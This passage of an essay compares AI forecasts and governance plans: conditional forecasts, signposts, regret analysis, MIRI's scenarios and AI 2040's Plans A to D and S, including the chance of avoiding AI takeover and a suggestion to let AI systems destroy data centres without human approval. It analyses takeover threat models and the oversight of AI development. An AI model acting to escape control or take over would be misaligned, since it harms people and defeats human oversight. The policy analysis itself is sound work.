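Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by assuming a scenario and estimating what would follow. People who disagree about how likely rapid progress is can still compare their views of its effects.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports expert estimates of the chance, by 2030, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 0.08% if AI progressed slowly and 1% if it progressed rapidly. Planners can combine these estimates with their own probability of rapid progress. If they treat all other progress as slow for simplicity, the overall risk is 0.17% when rapid progress has a 10% chance and 0.36% when it has a 30% chance, so tripling the probability of rapid progress roughly doubles the risk.

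Economic forecasts give another reason to ask conditional questions. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, and less because they disagree about when it will arrive. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects the American economy to grow by 3.3% a year until 2030, compared with 2.5% overall. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has growth of about 15%. The first scenario specifies what AI can do and the second how much work it actually takes over, but the gap still shows that a finance ministry can't forecast its tax revenue from the label "rapid" alone.

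Forecasters can also use conditional forecasts to identify useful signposts, which are observable events, named in advance, that show which scenario is unfolding. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a 2025 pilot with eight people experienced in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters. The pilot's organizers asked them whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

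| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition shrank the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their answer. A test in which AI beats people at day-long research tasks made little difference, since many participants already expected AI to pass it by 2027. A government that wanted a warning both groups would take seriously should therefore watch how AI performs on month-long projects.

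No signpost resolved the disagreement about what would happen next. The experts gave median probabilities above 18% to each of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters put each below 0.5%, and a gap remained even when a tenfold acceleration was assumed. Experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters disagreed about that and expected physical limits and human intervention to slow its effects. The study had only 18 participants, and their estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily change in a larger study.

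The AI Pathways workshop applied conditional forecasts to policy. Its organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, asked experts what would push the world towards each, and turned the twenty or so most important factors into questions about possible policies. The median probability that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on AI hardware policy. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned against treating the results as authoritative.

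The gap of 17 percentage points may also overstate or understate the effect of the chip restrictions themselves, and adding participants wouldn't fix this. A government that restricts chips probably already takes AI seriously, so a world with restrictions differs from one without them in other ways too, and the gap partly reflects those differences. To isolate the effect of the restrictions, forecasters would need to compare worlds that were alike until the government made its decision.

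The workshop's scenarios were also flawed, because one of their two axes combined takeoff speed with the number of leading powers. The other axis was cooperation versus competition. This grid has no obvious place for a slow takeoff that ends with one dominant country, as in Sytsma's development flywheel, or for a fast takeoff among several equal powers. Conditional forecasts help only with the scenarios that are listed, so they may miss both cases.

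### How far forecasts have missed

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. Todd had been more bullish than most people, but his forecast for the end of 2026 was 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, and models had reached 94% by September.

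LEAP's forecasts erred in the same direction. Only 23% of its experts predicted that AI would master FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. That happened 14 years early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 33% on a difficult coding test by the end of 2030, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached that score when the institute published the forecast. A reader noted that this meant solving five of fifteen problems, so that result alone is weak evidence.

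A dozen wrong forecasts like these may reflect a single surprise, because if AI improves faster than expected, it will beat forecasts of mathematics, coding and revenue all at once. Todd also covers only a short period, and scores and revenue are easier to check than effects on jobs or politics. Earlier forecasts suggest that no single group is a reliable guide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions from 2022, though many of those questions were not about AI.

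Still, if events fell between the AI experts' forecasts and the company leaders', a typology should cover at least that range, and LEAP's three scenarios don't. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) acknowledges that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the leaders' predictions. In January 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The AI Futures Project now also expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. If either is right, the world will reach something like the rapid scenario about three years early, and LEAP doesn't describe what would follow by 2030.

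A new set for 2030 should therefore start its slowest scenario from what AI could already do in late 2026, and include at least one scenario faster than "rapid". Anyone who then asks for probabilities should expect the extra scenario alone to raise the total people give to fast progress. For example, someone might believe there is a 10% chance of progress at least as fast as "rapid", but give an answer halfway between that belief and an even split across the listed scenarios. They would answer 22% with the old list of three scenarios and 30% with a list of four that includes two fast ones.

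## Choosing plans across scenario types

An official may not need a new plan when their estimate of the probability of fast AI progress rises from 22% to 30% because someone added scenarios to the list. The best plan changes only when the probability crosses certain points, and a ministry can work out roughly where those are. It can also look for a robust plan, which does acceptably under every scenario considered. A ministry prepares a contingent plan now and carries it out only if a named signpost appears. A hedge is a measure that leaves the planner worse off in the future they expect but limits the damage in another.

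### A worked example

Suppose a government thinks AI progress will be either gradual or fast. It can put its staff and money into slow institution-building, such as training inspectors and negotiating treaties. It can put them into emergency measures, such as legal powers to stop a training run and drills in using them. Or it can do some of each. The payoffs here are invented, and higher is better:

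| Plan | Gradual scenario | Fast scenario | Average at even odds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution-building | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Emergency measures | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Mixture | 8 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Regret is the gap between a plan's payoff and the best payoff available in the scenario that happens. If progress is fast, a government that only built institutions gets 2 when it could have had 8, so its regret is 6. The mixture's regret is never more than 2. If the government considers any payoff below 5 unacceptable, the mixture is also the only robust plan.

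Let p be the probability of the fast scenario. The expected payoffs are then:

- Institution-building: 10 − 8p
- Emergency measures: 4 + 4p
- Mixture: 8 − 2p

The mixture is the best plan when p is between one third and two thirds. Institution-building is better below that range, and emergency measures are better above it. The official should therefore build institutions at an estimate of 22% or 30%, but switch to the mixture at 35%. Biased probabilities do little harm near a threshold, because the two plans are almost equally good there. They do more harm when they move an estimate far past a threshold.

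Compromises don't always work this well. If the mixture's payoffs were 7 and 5, it would still have the smallest maximum regret, but its expected payoff would never exceed the better alternative's. A government that gave one small team both jobs might get even lower payoffs.

At even odds, a government that knew which scenario was coming would get 10 or 8, for an average of 9, which is 2 more than the mixture gives. A signpost that is right 80% of the time in either scenario raises the average to 7.8, or 0.8 more than the mixture. One that is right two thirds of the time adds nothing, because the government would do just as well by ignoring it and keeping the mixture. Even the more accurate signpost helps only if it appears while the government can still change its plan.

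### What can wait for better AI

Planners could save a lot of effort by leaving some problems for AI to solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an argument for leaving nearly all of them:

1. If superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what people want, it will take over, and all other preparation will have been pointless.
2. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve their other problems.
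3. So people should prepare only for the problem of alignment.

They accept this reasoning in some cases. Someone who searches for new drugs by hand today will make little difference if AI soon does the job far faster. But the second premise assumes that the AI arrives before the problem does, that the useful options are still open by then, and that the right people can and will use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to doubt this:

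- Some problems come first. A group could seize a country using AI well short of superintelligence. It would then control the superintelligence that might otherwise have helped to remove it.
- Some opportunities close. The last major treaty on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years, and governments may make important new agreements around 2027. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and leaders who take office now may still be there when superintelligence arrives.
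- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. America and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one has superintelligence, it has no such reason to share.
- Early work affects what help people get. Officials who handle sensitive material often can't use the best AI models, and changing the rules takes time. Developers also have to decide in advance what an AI should do if a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution.

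They conclude that people should start now on problems that meet any of these conditions. Nanotechnology and technologies for shaping human preferences can mostly wait, although it would be useful for a few people to become experts in them.

The bargain between America and China is the weakest part of the argument. The two countries aren't equally ignorant of who will win, and a country that thinks it has an 80% chance will demand much more than half. The winner could also break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge elsewhere that it is very hard to make such commitments credible.

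Early rules can also be bad, and if a space treaty lasts for 60 years, its mistakes will too. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly answer this by suggesting temporary rules, or rules that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. A conditional rule is easier to agree on because nobody loses anything by it yet, though somebody will still have to enforce it against the companies that have grown rich by then.

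People who consider an AI takeover very likely may still want to work only on alignment. If the chance of takeover is 70%, preparation that helps only in a world without one loses 70% of its value. It could still be worthwhile if it requires few resources and few others are doing it. Some of the work also helps with both problems. For example, a rule against secretly training an AI to be loyal to its owner makes it easier for outsiders to see what else its developers have trained into it.

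A position paper by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch quotes MacAskill and Moorhouse's concession that leaving problems to AI makes sense "in many cases" as an example of optimism about AGI. The quotation stops just before the words "But not always", so the criticism better fits the view that problems can always be left to AI, which MacAskill and Moorhouse reject. AlgorithmWatch also notes that they don't mention the environment here. The environment would be a good example of a problem that shouldn't be left to AI, because an ecosystem that collapses before superintelligence arrives may be impossible to restore.

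### Plans for different political situations

Governments can't choose freely among plans, because most plans need somebody else's cooperation. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended a "Plan A" and compared it with plans B, C, D and S. They are later versions of the Plans A to D that Ryan Greenblatt, one of its six co-authors, published in October 2025. The two sets partly match:

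| Political situation | MIRI's scenario | *AI 2040*'s plan | Main steps | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major powers agree to stop | Off Switch and Halt | S | Locate AI chips, monitor their use, ban frontier development | The race resumes |
| Major powers agree to go slowly | None | A | Locate chips, publish research, raise AI's abilities in stages | Both sides destroy the data centres built since the deal |
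| America seeks control | US National Project | B | Merge the leading AI projects and protect their lead; Plan B also sabotages China's | Switch to an international halt |
| Only America, or its leading company, will slow down | None | C | Spend part of the lead on safety | Rivals catch up and the race resumes |
| Nobody will slow down much | Light-Touch | D | Companies race under light regulation | Governments step in, through a national project or a halt |
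| Rivals threaten one another | Threat of Sabotage | None | Each power watches the others and is ready to disrupt their projects | Negotiate a verified agreement, or risk war |

Sabotage works as a deterrent only within a narrow range of security. AI projects must be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but insecure enough for rival governments to see their progress and disrupt it. A government that improves its security could therefore weaken the deterrent by accident.

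Barnett and Scher favour building and then using an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development. They rate a halt as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium risk for locking in bad values or governments. They rate every other scenario as high risk for at least one of these four dangers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats their conclusion that only the halt avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. But Barnett and Scher count the difficulty of arranging a halt as a separate drawback, so their ratings seem to apply to a halt that governments have already achieved. A government choosing what to attempt also needs to know what happens if negotiations fail.

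Plan A puts more effort into that question. In its scenario, America proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Companies declare their AI chips, inspectors check the declarations, and all new training stops while existing models continue to serve customers. By the end of the year, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Training resumes in 2030, but nearly all AI research has to be public. AI matches top human experts in 2035, and governments then hold it at that level while it helps with alignment research. The careful move to superintelligence begins in 2040.

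The fallback is "mutually assured compute destruction". America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its new ones in Canada, so that each country's data centres are within easy reach of the other. If the deal collapses, each country destroys its own data centres to keep its rival from capturing them. Both would then be left with chip stocks that roughly reflect their positions before the deal, and a renewed race would start at about its old pace.

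In *What Is AI 2040?*, Hamamoto (2026) reports estimates by Eli Lifland, another co-author, of what would happen if America attempted each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five co-authors' odds that each plan will actually happen. "C+" is a version of Plan C with domestic regulation.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds of happening |
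|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is very much not confident in the exact figures. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by another co-author, gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, 50% for a crude slowdown that only limits computing power, and 20% for Plan D. The condition that governments carry out the plan well probably explains much of the gap between 95% and 42%. Since a government can't choose to have everything go well, 42% is the better guide.

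The table can also show what a fallback is worth. Suppose a president seeks Plan A and China refuses. If the talks have used up the support for domestic rules, America is left with Plan D. On Lifland's figures, seeking the deal would then beat going straight to domestic regulation only if China had more than a 47% chance of accepting. If the president could still fall back on regulation, America would lose nothing by asking China first. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because much of its progress builds on American work.

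### What critics say about Plan A

Plan A allows the number of AI chips to keep growing while holding back software, which makes breaking the deal more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

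Plan A then depends on whether governments would destroy the data centres. Nuclear deterrence only has to discourage a first strike, but under the plan a country that catches its rival cheating has to strike first and lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. Davidson doubts that a president would destroy most of the economy, especially if voters had stopped worrying about AI.

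He tentatively prefers to stop the growth in chips first and let software improve slowly. Governments could easily add data centres later but would hate to destroy them, so this order keeps more options open. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that the more efficient systems may reason in ways people can't read.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains how countries would destroy each other's data centres but not how they would settle disputes. In the scenario, when America objects to a Chinese training method, the two presidents shout and threaten until China gives in. One of the plan's creators replied that public research and case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why either country would put much of its economy within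 a rival's reach without knowing how they would settle disputes.

The critic also fears surveillance, because nearly all AI use would run in data centres that governments can monitor. The reply was that people would have even less protection under plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries would have leading AI. It also included an offer to allow much more private use. A reader of the announcement by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) raised a different political problem, that a government convinced of the danger might simply take over the AI companies. Plan B includes something like this, but Plan A leaves the companies in private hands.

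Supporters of a complete halt have a good case if treaties last. *AI 2040* says that Plan S might be better than Plan A, and that its simplicity makes it harder for regulators to get wrong. But *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. If that risk stayed constant, a halt would have a 25% chance of lasting 20 years and a 12.5% chance of lasting 30. Barnett and Scher think the necessary safety research could take decades. Arms control precedents are mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that the START treaties between America and Russia lasted for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

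### Turning signposts into rules

A signpost is useful only if somebody is watching for it and has authority to act. These examples cover three types of scenario:

| Scenario | Indicator | Threshold | Who watches | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software explosion | Share of AI researchers' work that AI does | 50% | Government evaluators inside AI companies | A limit on computing power used for AI research |
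| Economic singularity | Index of lost jobs and pay | Office workers' combined pay 5% below its earlier trend for six months | National statistics office | A tax on company shares pays for income support |
| Several AI powers bound by a treaty | Share of AI chips that inspectors can't locate | 1% | Inspectors from each side | Surprise inspections, then a pause in training |

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the 50% threshold. They want people to agree on it beforehand because each advance may look too small to justify a response. The limit on research computing follows Kokotajlo's proposal to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. He cited estimates that leading companies use around half their computing power for AI research, and suggested cutting this to about 10%. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) proposes the conditional tax, with an index of job disruption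 as the trigger. The 5% threshold is only illustrative. The index should include pay because wages can collapse while unemployment stays low.

The threshold for a software explosion could be reached very soon. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads kept rising in a straight line from its August level, it would reach 50% in February 2027, though a measure that left out supervised work would give a later date. A company that wanted to avoid the limit could reclassify its work, describing an AI that designs an experiment as an assistant to the person who approves it, so evaluators would need to examine a random sample of projects themselves.

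An alarm is more likely to be false when the event it warns of is unlikely. Suppose an indicator triggers an alarm in 90% of fast scenarios and 10% of gradual ones. If the fast scenario initially had a 50% probability, an alarm raises it to 90%. If it initially had a 10% probability, an alarm raises it only to 50%, which in the worked example isn't enough to justify abandoning the mixture for emergency measures. It would be sensible to respond to the first alarm with inspections and more frequent reports, and to require further evidence before stopping anybody's work.

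Acting too early can make things worse. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that a badly timed slowdown may use up political support and the leader's advantage while chips continue to accumulate. Safety researchers could also spend the time studying a kind of AI that developers later replace.

The opposite danger is waiting for certainty, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to buying home insurance after smoke has appeared under the kitchen door. An indicator comes too late if the response can't be ready before the harm it is meant to prevent. The pay index has this weakness because people have already lost income by the time it moves. Centre for Future Generations' *AI labour shocks* also considers whether AI can replace jobs and whether the infrastructure exists to automate widely. Those conditions should appear before incomes fall, so a government could use them to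 decide when to get the tax and payment systems ready.

In a treaty on AI chips, protecting against late warnings makes it harder to protect against false ones. If an intelligence explosion takes days, a committee that deliberates for a week would act too late. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would remove the delay, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies before anybody had checked it. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had started. A treaty should therefore link its harshest penalties to things inspectors can count or see, such as missing chips or a disabled monitoring device, and give people time to check them.

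### Whether detailed plans distract

Planners who spend a month on data centres in Mongolia have a month less to improve their ministry. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that nobody in 1925 could have predicted the problems of the following century in detail. They recommend preparation that would help with many problems, including some that nobody has imagined. For example, a government could hire more technical experts and give officials secure access to good AI advice.

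A long plan, like a detailed story, can depend on too many things going right. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* identifies eight conditions that a Google safety plan requires. Even if each condition independently had a 90% chance of being met, the plan would have only a 43% chance of working. The essay recommends taking several actions that depend on different conditions, so that one unmet condition doesn't make them all fail.

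A plan may also be detailed about the wrong things. *AI 2040* covers everything from chip declarations to a citizen's dividend, but *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* expresses regret that the plan says little about what to do if AI advances more slowly than expected. A government that prepared only for the plan's 2029 crisis could neglect ordinary regulation for years.

The best argument for detailed plans is that they expose problems general advice can hide. The AI Futures Project calls this "scenario scrutiny" and argues that most AI policies look much less promising once somebody writes a plausible story in which they succeed. General advice such as "improve international cooperation" is hard to criticise, but Davidson could find the weakness in Plan A because it specified where the data centres would go and who would destroy them. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi says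 that people who think the plan will never happen should work on an alternative.

Detailed plans can also reveal what general preparation should include. A register of AI chips would help with Plan A, a complete halt or the enforcement of export controls. The 80,000 Hours summary says that the first equipment for checking how data centres use their chips would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Governments can develop it before they decide which agreement they want. A plan can also include notes on how decisions should change if events take a different course. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes advice for a company under Plan C that includes such notes.

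The objection is strongest for scenarios that leave time to plan after the warning. A ministry can work out the details of retraining programmes as job losses appear, if it has capable staff and money in reserve. But an intelligence explosion that lasts two weeks would leave too little time to negotiate who may shut down a foreign data centre. Detailed planning should therefore concentrate on the few decisions that people would have to make too quickly to work out at the time.
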